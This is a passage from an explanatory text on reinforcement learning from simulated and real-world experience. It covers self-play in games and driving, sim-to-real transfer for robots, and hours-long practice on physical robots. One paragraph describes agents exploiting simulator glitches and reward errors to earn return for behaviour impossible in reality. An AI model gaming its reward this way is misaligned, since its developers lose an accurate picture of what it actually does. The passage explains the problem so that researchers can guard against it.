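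AlphaZero made 700,000 training updates on 4,096 positions each, or about 2.9 billion positions, counting repeats. It overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours. During those hours, 5,000 of Google's specialised chips were generating games, and one chip would have needed more than two years to generate as many. In a 100-game match, the fully trained AlphaZero beat Stockfish 28 times and drew the other 72 games. It examined 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

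OpenAI Five applied self-play to Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that a game requires about 20,000 decisions per player, compared with about 80 moves in chess, and that each team sees only part of the map. The agent trained with PPO, playing 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. Older opponents help because an agent that trains only against its latest version can cycle through strategies without improving overall, like a rock-paper-scissors player who switches from rock to paper to scissors, beating the previous choice each time.

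The game engine ran on CPUs at about half normal speed because this allowed slightly more than twice as many games to run in parallel. OpenAI (2019) reported a total of about 45,000 years of play over ten months, and acknowledged that so much experience "can be impractical outside of a game or simulated environment".

In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although people had abandoned 3,140 of the games counted as wins. Twenty-nine teams found ways to beat it. The matches used a reduced version of the game, with only 17 of the 117 characters and without a few items, and hand-written scripts decided what to buy. These limits make the result less general, but the game was still very complicated.

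### Humanoid walking in 15 minutes

Physics simulators are less exact, but robots can now learn in them very quickly. In December 2025, Seo and colleagues at Amazon published a method that trains humanoid walking in 15 minutes on one RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. The policies also ran on two physical robots, a Unitree G1 and a Booster T1. The method uses SAC and TD3, which reuse data, and an unusually simple reward.

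Reward functions for humanoids often have 20 or more terms, many of which prescribe how the robot should move. Seo and colleagues used fewer than ten, which fall into seven groups:

| What the reward measures | Effect |
|---|---|
| Match to the target speed and turning rate | makes the robot walk as commanded |
| Height of the swinging foot | makes it lift its feet |
| Distance from a default pose | discourages extreme joint angles |
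| Angle and crossing of the feet | keeps the feet parallel and apart |
| Each step without a fall | rewards balance |
| Tilt of the torso | keeps the body upright |
| Change from one action to the next | makes movement smoother |

The target speed changes every ten seconds, and 20% of the targets are zero so that the robot also learns to stand. Standing still gets the full speed reward only when the target is zero, whereas the *Humanoid* reward is high even for a robot that stands still.

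The penalties start small and grow as the robot learns to stay up longer, which makes early exploration easier. Knox and colleagues suggested a similar approach for collision penalties in driving. An episode ends when anything other than a foot touches the ground. Training also uses the robot's symmetry to encourage an even gait. To prepare the policy for physical robots, the simulator includes rough ground, pushes every five to ten seconds and random changes to the physics.

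Each action is limited based on the joint's range, so the algorithm doesn't waste time on impossible targets. Large batches of up to about 8,000 transitions and several network updates per simulation step also helped. A discount factor of 0.97 worked well for walking, but copying a recorded human movement required 0.99. A reward 100 steps away keeps 5% of its value with 0.97 and 37% with 0.99. Copying movements also took more hardware, with four larger cards running 16,384 simulated robots. One of the resulting policies let a physical G1 perform a dance more than two minutes long.

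The 15-minute figure is based on how well the policy followed its target speed in simulation, and the evidence from the physical robots is mainly demonstrations. The short training time is still very useful because engineers usually train a policy, try it on a robot, correct the simulator or the reward, and train again. At 15 minutes per run, they can train 32 times in an eight-hour day.

Off-policy methods may not be the best choice for other robot tasks. When Joshi and colleagues trained one policy on up to 50 robot-arm tasks, PPO reached a much higher success rate than SAC, in less time. They found that the main difficulty in learning many tasks was estimating values, which SAC depends on heavily. Seo and colleagues trained a separate policy for each kind of behaviour and had to tune SAC carefully to make it stable.

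### Driving among copies

A traffic simulator needs other drivers as well as physics. Recorded drivers don't react to a new car, and simple scripted ones react in only a few ways. Self-play can instead use copies of the learning policy as the other drivers.

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple did this in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025) with Gigaflow, the system that far outscored the Tartu policies in the CARLA driving simulator. Gigaflow runs 38,400 simulated worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users, on random variations of eight maps with 136 km of road. One network with six million parameters controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian. As in the Tartu work, the reward weights vary between road users, and so do their size and abilities. Road users can't see one another's goals or reward weights, so each has to cope with drivers who may run a red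 light.

Gigaflow uses eight graphics cards to simulate and learn from 42 years of driving every hour. A full run takes less than ten days and covers a trillion steps, or 9,500 years and 1.6 billion kilometres of driving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues estimate the cost at under $5 per million kilometres, which comes to less than $8,000 for the whole run.

Most of this driving is routine. On an empty, straight road, the critic predicts the return well, so the advantages are close to zero and PPO barely changes the policy. Gigaflow therefore drops up to 80% of the steps before each update and keeps those with the largest advantages, positive or negative.

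One test blocked several lanes of a motorway, so that all the cars had to merge into a single lane. It gives an idea of how much experience the policy needed:

| Training steps | Result |
|---|---|
| 100 million | Cars leave their lanes and crash |
| 1 billion | Cars avoid crashes, but only those on the right get through |
| 10 billion | Cars in the far left lane sometimes get through |
| 100 billion | Every car gets through |

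A hundred billion steps correspond to about 90 million kilometres, so nobody could have trained this policy by trial and error on real roads.

The finished policy beat the best earlier systems on three driving benchmarks, although it had not trained on any of them and had never seen human driving. On one benchmark, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined every collision and judged the policy to be at fault in five.

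In a longer test in Gigaflow itself, cars drove an average of 3 million km between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 km per crash reported to the police, but this doesn't mean that the simulated cars are safer. They all used the same policy with cautious settings, and they received the positions of nearby vehicles directly instead of having to recognise them with cameras. The paper says that claims about the physical world require testing there.

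Gigaflow's driving is also less human than its benchmark results might suggest. On Waymo's realism test, recorded human driving scores 0.72 and a policy that never moves scores 0.50. Gigaflow scored 0.62, about halfway between them.

Copies of one policy can learn habits that work only with each other. The Tartu cars, for example, often gave way when they had priority, which could confuse a human driver. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) therefore mixes the copies with scripted road users. Its simulator adds roadworks, crashed cars, pedestrians who cross in the wrong place and vehicles that follow hand-written rules to real maps.

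TerraZero's policy scored 94.2 on the nuPlan driving benchmark, just ahead of Gigaflow's 93.8. On a benchmark of rare situations, such as roadworks and accidents, it scored 70.9, while the best earlier system scored 63.7. Wu and colleagues attribute this improvement to practice on similar scenes. But on the realism test it scored 0.63, barely higher than Gigaflow, so greater variety in training did little to make the driving more humanlike.

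TerraZero is also faster than Gigaflow, running 2.8 million steps per second on eight graphics cards. Wu and colleagues list Gigaflow at 530,000 steps per second, which would make TerraZero about five times as fast. But Gigaflow's own figure is 4.4 billion steps per hour, or about 1.2 million per second, which would make TerraZero a little over twice as fast.

Another approach, used in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), is to add some human driving data to self-play. *SHRED* (2026) uses no human data. It gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians separate physics, rewards and goals, whereas in Gigaflow even pedestrians follow the equations of motion for a vehicle.

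### Self-play from pixels

Gigaflow and TerraZero give the policy a list of nearby objects, but many self-driving systems work directly from camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) introduces Gigapixel, a simulator that draws what each car would see. Vehicles and pedestrians are plain boxes, lanes are flat strips and traffic lights are small spheres. These images show enough for driving decisions and are simple enough for the simulator to produce about 50,000 steps per second on one graphics card.

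The policy network now required more computation than drawing the images. Reinforcement learning often needs billions of steps, and each step requires calculations through the network, both to choose an action and to learn from it. This is practical for a small network that takes lists as input, but using reinforcement learning to train a large image-processing network directly would have required far too much computation.

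Rowe and colleagues used reinforcement learning only for a small teacher, which received exact positions and trained for 25 billion steps. The image-based student then learned by DAgger, an imitation method in which an expert labels the states that the learner reaches. The student drove every car in the scene. At each state, the program copied the simulation, let the teacher drive on from there, and used the teacher's path as the label. A teacher inside a simulator can supply millions of these labels, which a human expert couldn't do.

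In a test with a smaller image network, this method reached a good driving score in about 3,000 times fewer steps than direct reinforcement learning. A path shows the student what to do, which a reward can't do because it only scores past actions. The comparison excludes the teacher's 25 billion steps, but each took little compute, and one teacher can train several students.

To adapt the network to real images, Rowe and colleagues retrained only the part that interprets them. They tested it in HUGSIM, a realistic simulator built from recordings of real streets. The retrained network scored 38.5, while the same network trained to copy human drivers scored 35.7. The difference was larger with a simpler version of the network (33.2 to 20.7).

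Most of the improvement in the second result came from practising in states that the student itself had reached, and a smaller part came from self-play. In the same simulator, the simpler network scored 18.6 with behaviour cloning, 30.1 with DAgger and one learning car per scene, and 33.2 when self-play was added.

On the hardest HUGSIM scenes, the network that copied humans outscored Rowe and colleagues' policy, 32.5 to 21.6. They found that the network tended to drive fast and outrun aggressive cars, while their policy gave way and got stuck. When their policy collided, it was moving at 2 m/s on average, compared with 5.3 m/s for the network. A policy trained in a world of boxes also can't learn about debris, bad weather or poor light.

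### What simulated experience costs

The computing power needed for training varies widely. OpenAI Five used up to 1,536 graphics cards at its peak, while one is enough to train a humanoid to walk. The amount depends on the length of the task, the complexity of the simulation and the size of the network. Rough ground, for example, slows walking simulations because the contacts are harder to calculate.

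Each environment also takes engineering work. Dota 2 already existed, but OpenAI's team had to represent each observation as about 16,000 numbers. They also had to adapt the agent more than twenty times in ten months as the game or their code changed, including a switch to a new version of the game eight days before the match against the world champions. When Joshi and colleagues moved 50 robot-arm tasks to a simulator that runs on graphics cards, they had to adjust the reward for every task. Some researchers instead train a network to imitate the environment, which avoids writing the rules but requires suitable data.

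Agents can also exploit errors in the simulator, for the same reason that they exploit errors in the reward. If random behaviour triggers a glitch once in a million steps, the glitch will occur about 300 times in 300 million steps, and training will make it more common if it increases the return. In a video game, a bug is part of the environment, so a score obtained with it is real even if the designer dislikes the method. But an agent that exploits a bug in a physics simulator can earn reward for behaviour that is impossible in the real world.

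Sisask and colleagues encountered this in Tartu, where their simulated cars took sharp bends at impossible speeds because the simulator had no limit on tyre grip. On a flat bend with a radius of 20 metres, and with a typical friction coefficient of 1, the highest possible speed is

√(1 × 9.81 × 20) ≈ 14 m/s

or about 50 km/h. After they added a friction limit, a car that entered a bend too fast slid wide. This error was easy to notice, because anyone can see that a car is cornering too fast. A slight error in how a robot's foot grips the floor is much harder to spot and may come to light only when the physical robot falls.

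## Moving from the simulator to the physical world

A policy trained in simulation eventually has to run on a physical robot, which the simulator describes only approximately. The difference between the simulator and the physical system is the reality gap. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) distinguish it from the performance gap, which is the difference between a policy's return in simulation and its return on the robot. Some reality gap always remains because no simulator is perfect, but the performance gap can be small if the policy tolerates the simulator's errors.

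### Where simulators go wrong

The main errors concern contact, motors, sensors, appearance, and anything the designers simplified or left out:

| Source | Typical simulator | Physical world |
|---|---|---|
| Friction and contact | Rigid bodies touch at a few points | Materials deform, and friction changes with speed |
| Motors | The requested torque arrives at once | Torque arrives late, gears have slack and a weak battery lowers the maximum |
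| Sensors | Each reading has an independent random error | Errors drift, persist and depend on temperature |
| Appearance | Clean surfaces and an ideal camera | Glare, lens distortion and clutter |
| Objects and people | Simple shapes and scripted people | Cables bend, parts wear out and people do unexpected things |

Small errors can matter a lot when a robot moves fast. If a knee turns at 5 radians per second and its motor responds 20 milliseconds late, the joint is 0.1 radians, or almost 6 degrees, from where it would be without the delay. That delay lasts one full step for a policy that makes 50 decisions a second.

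The type of sensor error can matter as much as its size. If a tilt sensor has independent errors of about 1 degree, averaging ten readings reduces the typical error to about 0.3 degrees. If the sensor reads 1 degree too high all morning, averaging doesn't help. A policy trained only with independent errors may rely on an average that is wrong on the robot.

### How training makes the errors worse

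On a floor with friction coefficient μ, a robot's feet slip if it accelerates faster than about μ × 9.81 m/s². Suppose μ is 1.0 in the simulator but 0.6 on the real floor, so the limits are 9.8 and 5.9 m/s². A policy that never accelerates faster than 4 m/s² works on both floors. But if the reward is higher for quick starts, training will increase the robot's acceleration until it approaches 9.8 m/s², and the physical robot will slip.

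The simulator is equally wrong in both cases, but the error matters only in the second, because training moved the policy into the range where the simulator and the real floor differ. The simulated return is in effect a proxy for the real one, so it can keep rising while real performance falls, as happened with the learned reward models that Gao and colleagues studied.

Aljalbout and colleagues define the objective of transfer as minimising the performance gap between the simulator and the physical world. The objective also has to include a high return on the physical robot, because a robot that lies still earns the same return in both settings and would meet the definition taken literally.

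### Domain randomisation

The most common remedy is to train in many slightly different simulators instead of one. At the start of each episode, the program draws new values for properties such as mass, friction, motor delay and lighting. If ξ stands for one such set of values and J(π, ξ) for the expected return of policy π in that version of the simulator, training maximises

E over ξ of J(π, ξ)

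which is the average over all the versions. The learning rule itself doesn't change. The hope is that a policy that works in all these versions will also work in the real world, even if none of them matches it exactly.

This robustness usually has a price. Suppose a fast gait earns 100 when the friction coefficient is at least 0.8, but earns 0 on anything more slippery because the robot falls. A careful gait earns 70 everywhere. The better choice depends on the range of friction in training:

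| Friction in training | Average for the fast gait | Average for the careful gait |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1.0 | 100 | 70 |
| 0.75 to 1.0 | 80 | 70 |
| 0.6 to 1.0 | 50 | 70 |

With the widest range, training selects the careful gait, which scores 30 points less than the fast gait on a real floor with a friction coefficient of 0.9. With the middle range, it selects the fast gait, even though the robot falls in a fifth of the simulators. A high average can therefore hide failures in a minority of conditions. Adversarial training deals with this by adding a second agent that learns to apply the pushes most likely to make the robot fall.

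Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, tested randomisation on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. They trained two policies with random variations in the robot's body, one with friction also varied between 0.6 and 1.0 and the other with friction fixed at 1.0. On a wet vinyl sheet, the robot fell in 3 of 10 trials with the fixed-friction policy and in none of 10 with the varied-friction policy. This is weak evidence that varying friction helps, because if the policies were equally stable, all three falls would still occur with the fixed-friction policy about one time in ten.

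The result was clearer on a slope, where a policy trained only on flat ground and without randomisation fell in 9 of 10 attempts to walk across the side of an incline. It had walked about as well as the others on flat ground in the same facility, which imitates the surface of the Moon. A policy trained on slopes of up to 20 degrees either crossed the incline or stopped partway and stood there. Naik and colleagues suspect that it had learned in simulation to stop to avoid the penalty for falling, the same kind of caution as in the example of the two gaits.

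The policy trained on slopes took 350 million steps, compared with 250 million for the policy trained with only friction varied. The extra steps take about four minutes on one consumer graphics card, so the added training time hardly matters for walking.

### Correcting the simulator

Engineers can also measure the robot and make the simulator more accurate, which allows them to randomise over a narrower range. Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning* describes the gap as the mismatch between the next state in the simulator and the next state in reality. System identification looks for the simulator settings e that make this mismatch as small as possible on recorded movements:

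minimise over e the sum of ‖x_real(t+1) − f_sim(x(t), u(t), e)‖²

Here x(t) is the recorded state, u(t) is the action and f_sim is the simulator's calculation of the next state. For example, if an engineer slides a robot's rubber foot across the floor at 2 m/s and it stops after 0.4 metres, the friction coefficient is

2² / (2 × 9.81 × 0.4) ≈ 0.51

Real systems have many unknown settings that affect the same movement, so engineers usually fit them together by computer.

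This works only if some setting of the simulator matches reality. If the simulator treats a rubber hose as a rigid rod, no choice of mass or friction will make it bend. A residual model, which is a network trained on the differences between simulated and real movements, can help by correcting the simulator's predictions. Aljalbout and colleagues describe residual models for the air forces on fast drones and for a soft robotic arm. Another method leaves the simulator unchanged and uses a network to convert each action chosen in simulation into one that produces the same movement on the physical robot.

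These corrections are reliable only for the kinds of movement in the data. A policy trained in the corrected simulator may move the robot differently, so engineers often have to test it on the robot, record more data and train again.

Sometimes it is easier to avoid the parts of the world that are hard to simulate. Depth images, which record distances, are easier to simulate than colour images. A fast low-level controller can correct errors in the time between the policy's decisions, and a slower robot is less sensitive to delays and to errors in the simulated physics.

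### Policies that infer the physics

Domain randomisation makes a policy overcautious partly because the policy has no information about which version of the world it is in. In the two-gait example, a robot that could detect how slippery the floor was would use the fast gait on the half of floors with enough grip and the careful one on the rest. It would average 85 over the widest range, compared with 70 for the careful gait alone.

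The simulator knows the friction, but the physical robot doesn't. Teacher-student training, which lecture slides from Stanford (2026) explain with an example from walking, gets around this in two stages:

1. PPO trains a teacher that receives almost everything in the simulator, including friction, terrain, contacts and outside forces.
2. A student learns to imitate the teacher, using only a recent history of measurements that the physical robot also has, such as joint angles and body motion.

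The history contains clues about the hidden conditions. For instance, if a foot slides further than usual after a push, the floor is probably slippery. In a version called rapid motor adaptation, one network compresses the hidden conditions into a short list of numbers, which the policy receives as input. A second network then learns to estimate the same numbers from recent movement, so the policy can adjust while the robot is walking, without further training. The falling policy for the Unitree G1 uses a similar method.

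However, a student can't always copy its teacher. A teacher that is given the state of the ground ahead can stride onto a dry patch, while a student without cameras can't detect that the patch is dry until its foot lands. One solution is to combine imitation with reinforcement learning, so that the student can depart from the teacher's choices when it lacks the teacher's information. Another is to train only one policy and give the hidden state to its critic. The critic can use information that is unavailable in the real world because the robot doesn't need the critic after training.

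### Landmark transfers

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Ilge Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI trained a policy entirely in simulation to control a robot hand. A conventional program worked out which faces to turn, and the policy controlled the fingers. Training began in a single version of the simulator, and the range of physics and appearance widened automatically whenever the policy did well. The policy had a memory, so it could adapt to the hand it was controlling.

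Training used the equivalent of about 13,000 years of experience. In ten attempts at a very hard scramble, which takes 26 face rotations to undo, the physical hand got at least halfway in six and solved the cube in two. The cube had built-in sensors that measured the angles of its faces. The result showed that such a complicated skill could transfer to the physical world, but a success rate of 20% is far too low for practical use.

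*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), by Jonas Degrave, Federico Felici and colleagues, moved a policy from simulation to a fusion experiment in Lausanne. A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel that uses magnetic fields to hold very hot, electrically charged gas. The policy controlled 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. The simulator was known to be inaccurate in some conditions, so the researchers kept the policy away from them by using penalties and ending simulated runs early. This also gave the policy less opportunity to exploit the simulator's errors. In one experiment, the typical error was less than a centimetre in the plasma's shape and less than 1% in its electric current. In another, the policy kept two separate plasmas in the vessel for the full 200 milliseconds of the test.

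Elia Kaufmann, Leonard Bauersfeld and colleagues reported the third result in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023). Their drone, Swift, raced against three human champions and won 15 of 25 races. Its fastest time beat the best human time by about half a second. The researchers had flown the real drone, measured how its movements and position estimates differed from the simulation, and added these differences to the simulator before training it further. All the races were on one indoor track that Swift had trained on, so they don't show how well it would fly somewhere new.

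### Walking transfers routinely

By 2026, walking controllers trained in simulation routinely worked on physical robots. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes ten humanoids that walk with the same simulation-trained network, without adjustments for individual robots. Figure varied the robots' physics during training, and a controller on each robot corrects the torques at least a thousand times a second. *From Simulation to Reality*, a thesis, reports that one set of methods transferred to six robot platforms within weeks. Controllers trained to track recorded human movements also transfer well, as the dancing G1 showed.

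Several things make walking easier to transfer to a physical robot. The robot's own body is the most complicated object in the simulation, and engineers can measure it once and reuse the measurements everywhere. Many walking policies don't use cameras, so differences in appearance don't affect them. A robot can also correct a slightly misplaced step with the next one.

### Manipulation is harder

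Objects vary in shape, weight and surface, and a robot that handles them usually has to recognise them with a camera. Small errors in contact can also make the robot drop an object. Paxton (2026) writes in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* that reinforcement learning has yet to deliver strong results in manipulation because these tasks are difficult to simulate accurately.

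Much recent work starts from a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. These models usually learn from demonstrations first, and reinforcement learning in simulation then improves them.

Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *RLinf-VLA*, found no increase in real-world success in a small test of this approach. A model trained only on demonstrations closed a drawer in 8 of 10 attempts on a physical robot, and it had the same success rate after further training with reinforcement learning in simulation. The further-trained version pushed the drawer more directly, whereas the earlier one had copied unnecessary movements from its human demonstrators. With ten trials each, the true success rate of either version could plausibly be between 49% and 94%, so the test could easily have missed a real improvement.

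A larger test gave a much better result. In *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds*, Choi, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model design 100 tabletop scenes, which another program turned into simulations with movable objects. The model controlling the robot received a reward only for placing the right object in the right place. In 240 trials across 12 real scenes, reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 21.7% to 75%. The variety of scenes seems to have been important, since in simulation, models trained on 50 scenes did 24.7 percentage points better on new scenes than models trained on one.

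*Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports more than 10,000 real-world trials of models trained entirely in simulation, and finds that simulating each scene more realistically also improves transfer.

### A reasoning model on a real robot

In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (November 2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B by reinforcement learning, without any demonstrations. Qwen3.8-27B is an openly available language model that can interpret images and reasons in text before it answers. On each turn, the model receives the camera images, reasons about the task and writes how far the robot's hand should move and rotate. A conventional controller carries out the movement and stops before the next turn.

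Training used a sparse reward and the same group-based advantages as GRPO, which need at least an occasional success. Tang and colleagues therefore began with tasks that the model already completed about 2% of the time, and added harder tasks once it had begun to succeed at those too. The model's success rate on LIBERO, a collection of 40 simulated tasks, rose from 1.6% to 74.4%.

They then tried it on a physical two-armed robot that it had never controlled. It had to pick up an object in 20 trials and push three blocks into a straight row in 10. The version that had reached 74.4% in simulation succeeded in only 7 of the 30 trials. After more simulated training on these two tasks, it succeeded in 18.

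| Version of the model | Picking up, simulated | Aligning blocks, simulated | Both tasks, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.7% | 13.0% | 0 of 30 |
| After training on LIBERO | 39.9% | 17.0% | 7 of 30 (23%) |
| After more training on these two tasks | 71.2% | 78.8% | 18 of 30 (60%) |

Most of the drop from 74.4% to 23% comes from the change of tasks rather than the move to a physical robot. With the same mix of tasks as in the real trials, the LIBERO-trained version would succeed about 32% of the time in simulation, compared with 23% in reality, and the final version about 74%, compared with 60%. Thirty trials are too few to measure these differences precisely, and the simulated robot was a different model from the real one.

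The model probably transfers more easily because it only chooses where the hand should go, and the arm comes to rest after every movement. Simulator errors in motor delay and fast motion therefore matter much less than they would for a running robot. However, this control is slow, because each movement requires an average of about 4.3 seconds of computation beforehand, even on a fast data-centre chip.

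### Building simulators from real scenes

Kyle Vedder argues in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that robots will follow the path of language models, which first learned by imitating huge amounts of text and then became more reliable at tasks such as mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning. He thinks robot models are still at the imitation stage and have similar reliability problems. Developers often use DAgger to correct them, but he considers it unrealistic for people to supply corrections for every new task. He therefore expects reinforcement learning to take over, and is highly confident that the best way to do this will be "Real to (Traditional) Sim to Real", in which engineers turn a real scene into a conventional physics simulation, train the robot there and return it to the real scene.

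Practising on the physical robot instead of in a simulator limits how many places it can practise in. Choi and colleagues point out that training on a few physical scenes can turn a broadly capable model into one that works only in those scenes. A simulated copy of a real kitchen can have thousands of variations in lighting, objects and friction.

World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a system that rebuilds real tasks as simulations and trains policies in them without real-world training data. In five tasks, including plugging in cables and moving test tubes, robots worked for an hour without human intervention. The company also tested whether simulation could identify the better of two policies, which is often more useful than predicting exact success rates. Policies that did better in 2,000 simulated trials also did better in 100 real ones. That comparison used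 only one task, in which one robot arm passes a cube to another, and the company reported all these results about its own system.

There are good reasons to doubt the "traditional" part of Vedder's prediction. *learned sims* argues that simulators will have to be learned from data, because conventional ones will reach their limits as robots take on more varied work, much as hand-designed computer vision did before deep learning. Paxton also sees learned world models as a way around the difficulty of simulating manipulation, although he notes that powerful ones often need too much computation for reinforcement learning. World Labs combines physics simulation with a generative model, and says that consistent accuracy across different tasks takes "more than a traditional simulator can do".

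The comparison with language models is also imperfect, because they can train on real code, which has no reality gap. The longer a policy trains on a simulated cable, the more it may depend on the simulator's errors. Vedder's case is therefore strongest for rigid objects, which conventional simulators handle fairly well, and weakest for cloth, cables and other things that bend.

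## Learning where no accurate simulator exists

Cloth and cables are hard to simulate, even though engineers know the physical laws that govern them. Simulators still can't precisely reproduce complex contact, soft materials, fluids or uneven ground in real time, according to *物理人工智能，加速走进现实世界* (2026), a People's Daily article on AI for physical machines. Patients, customers and markets are harder to simulate because there is no agreed set of equations to start from.

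| Task | Why it is hard to simulate | What a failed attempt costs |
|---|---|---|
| Handling soft or cluttered objects | Shapes and contacts change constantly | Robot time, breakages and tidying up |
| Treating a patient | Bodies respond differently, for reasons nobody measures | Possible harm or death |
| Talking with a person | Replies depend on mood, knowledge and trust | The person's time and goodwill |
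| Trading in a market | Other traders react to each trade | Money |
| Running a month-long project | The outcome depends on many people and events | A month |

Without a simulator, each attempt takes as long as the task itself, so a thousand month-long projects, run one after another, would take 83 years. Failures do real damage, and nobody can reset a patient's health the way they can reset a simulator, by overwriting a few dozen numbers. Rewards are also harder to calculate without the exact positions a simulator provides, so a person or another program has to judge the result.

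The agent can practise on the real system if failures there are tolerable. Otherwise, it can learn from records of what others did or from a model of the environment trained on data.

### Hours of practice on a real robot

Early work on physical robots relied on many attempts. QT-Opt, a grasping system from 2018, trained on more than 580,000 real grasps, according to *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026). One robot making a grasp every ten seconds would need 67 days to collect that many.

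Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the practice time to hours with a system called HIL-SERL. For each new task, they follow these steps:

1. A person steers the robot through the task about ten times, which produces roughly 200 images of success and 1,000 of other situations.
2. A classifier learns to tell them apart, and its answer becomes a sparse reward.
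3. The person demonstrates the whole task 20 to 30 times.
4. The robot practises, and the person takes over briefly when it gets stuck or is about to do something it can't undo.

A script or a person resets the scene between attempts, and a low-level controller limits how hard the robot can push. The learning rule is off-policy and closely related to SAC. Half of each training batch comes from the human data and half from the robot's own practice. The corrections are stored in both datasets.

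DAgger would train the policy to copy the human's corrections. HIL-SERL instead treats them as experience with rewards, so the policy can improve on a clumsy correction. Luo and colleagues advise against long corrections that end in success, especially early in training, because they lead the critic to overestimate the value of the states before the human took over, from which the robot could not have succeeded alone.

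The 12 tasks included inserting a memory card into a computer, assembling parts of a shelf and knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. After training, the robot succeeded in all 100 trials of each task. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours per task, except for fitting a timing belt, which took 6 hours. Even at 50 decisions a second, 2.5 hours is only 450,000 steps, compared with the 300 million that Atwi and colleagues used for walking.

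Imitation learning succeeded 49.7% of the time on average, even though it had as much human help as reinforcement learning on ten of the tasks. It was also slower, taking 9.6 seconds per task compared with 5.4 for reinforcement learning. The discount factor in reinforcement learning makes an early success worth more than a late one, whereas imitation copies the person's pace.

The human help was essential. On three tasks, training without demonstrations or corrections never produced a success. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the robot flipped an object in a pan every time, inserted the memory card in 48% of trials and never fitted a car dashboard panel. The tasks are also short, and each has its own policy and classifier. *ReF-HIL*, a 2026 successor, still begins each task with 20 demonstrations and has a person correct the robot during training.

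### Longer tasks with a pretrained model

Folding laundry or making coffee takes minutes and can go wrong in many more ways. For π*0.6, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) started with a large vision-language-action model that the company Physical Intelligence had trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The robot attempts a task, sometimes with human corrections, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The reward is −1 for every step until the task is done, with a large penalty for failing.

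The value of a state on a successful attempt is therefore minus the number of steps still needed. Suppose the critic predicts 100 more steps, and after 10 steps it predicts 70. The advantage of those actions is −10 − 70 + 100 = +20, because they saved 20 steps. If the critic instead predicted 110 more steps after those 10, the advantage would be −20.

The policy trains on all the recorded actions, good and bad, with an extra input that labels each one's advantage as positive or negative. When the robot is working, that input is set to positive. PPO would need the probability of each action, which this kind of network doesn't readily provide. Amin and colleagues tried an approximate version of PPO on the same data, and it did much worse.

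Practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour on espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The success rate was above 90% on every main task except the varied laundry. For box assembly, each of two rounds of practice used 600 attempts without human help and 360 with corrections. Each attempt could last up to ten minutes, so a round could take up to 160 robot-hours. Output fell after the first round, then rose to about twice its starting level after the second.

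People still had to label the attempts, correct mistakes and reset the scene. They also provided much of the exploration, because the policy mostly repeated behavior it had already learned, with small random variations.

### Automatic judges and resets

A reward model that works for many tasks would save people from training a new classifier for each one. In *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a network called VLAC to estimate task progress between two images. It learned from more than 4,000 hours of video of people and robots performing tasks, with labels calculated from the time of each image in its video. If a video lasts ten seconds, the step from second 2 to second 6 covers 4 of the remaining 8 seconds, so the label is 50%. The label is negative if the two images are reversed and zero if they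 are paired with the wrong instruction.

With VLAC's estimates as a shaped reward, PPO raised the success rate on four robot-arm tasks from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts. Each success rate comes from only 10 trials, so a measured 90% is compatible with a true rate of 60%. Zhai and colleagues also tried three kinds of human help and reported that all of them improved the results, with average success rising from 88% to between 93% and 98%. But on scooping rice, robots trained without help succeeded in 10 of 10 trials, while two versions trained with help succeeded in 8 and 7, and these differences could easily be chance.

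Zhai and colleagues also tested whether more robots learn faster. To reach 80% success at placing a bowl, two robots needed 325 attempts each, four needed 147 each, and eight needed 64 each, which took 25 minutes. The total number of attempts fell only from 650 with two robots to 512 with eight, so most of the gain came from working in parallel. A single robot needed about as many attempts as each robot in the group of four, so far fewer in total. They attribute this to its unchanging background, since several robots have to learn to ignore differences between their workplaces.

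Resets are harder to automate. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Find Something You Can't Do* that a robot that can restore any scene after any accident may already have most of the skills it is supposed to learn. Their system, FIND, therefore leaves the objects where they are after each attempt. A vision-language model identifies which of eight tasks are possible from there, and the robot practises one of them. Each task is paired with one that undoes it, as with opening and closing a drawer.

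FIND favours tasks at which the robot often fails. If the robot has recently succeeded at one possible task 90% of the time and at another 40% of the time, their weights are 0.1 and 0.6, and FIND picks the harder one 86% of the time. The vision-language model then compares images from before and after the attempt to judge whether it succeeded. In a test on 100 such pairs, GPT-5.6 Terra's labels matched the human labels for all 100 pairs.

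The robot model stays fixed, and a small second network learns to adjust the robot's movements. The robot uses an adjustment only if a critic estimates that it will help. Over five runs, the average success rate, as judged by people, rose from 55% to 71.9%. In one six-hour run of 456 attempts, a person had to step in 30 times, usually because the robot had dropped an object in an awkward position.

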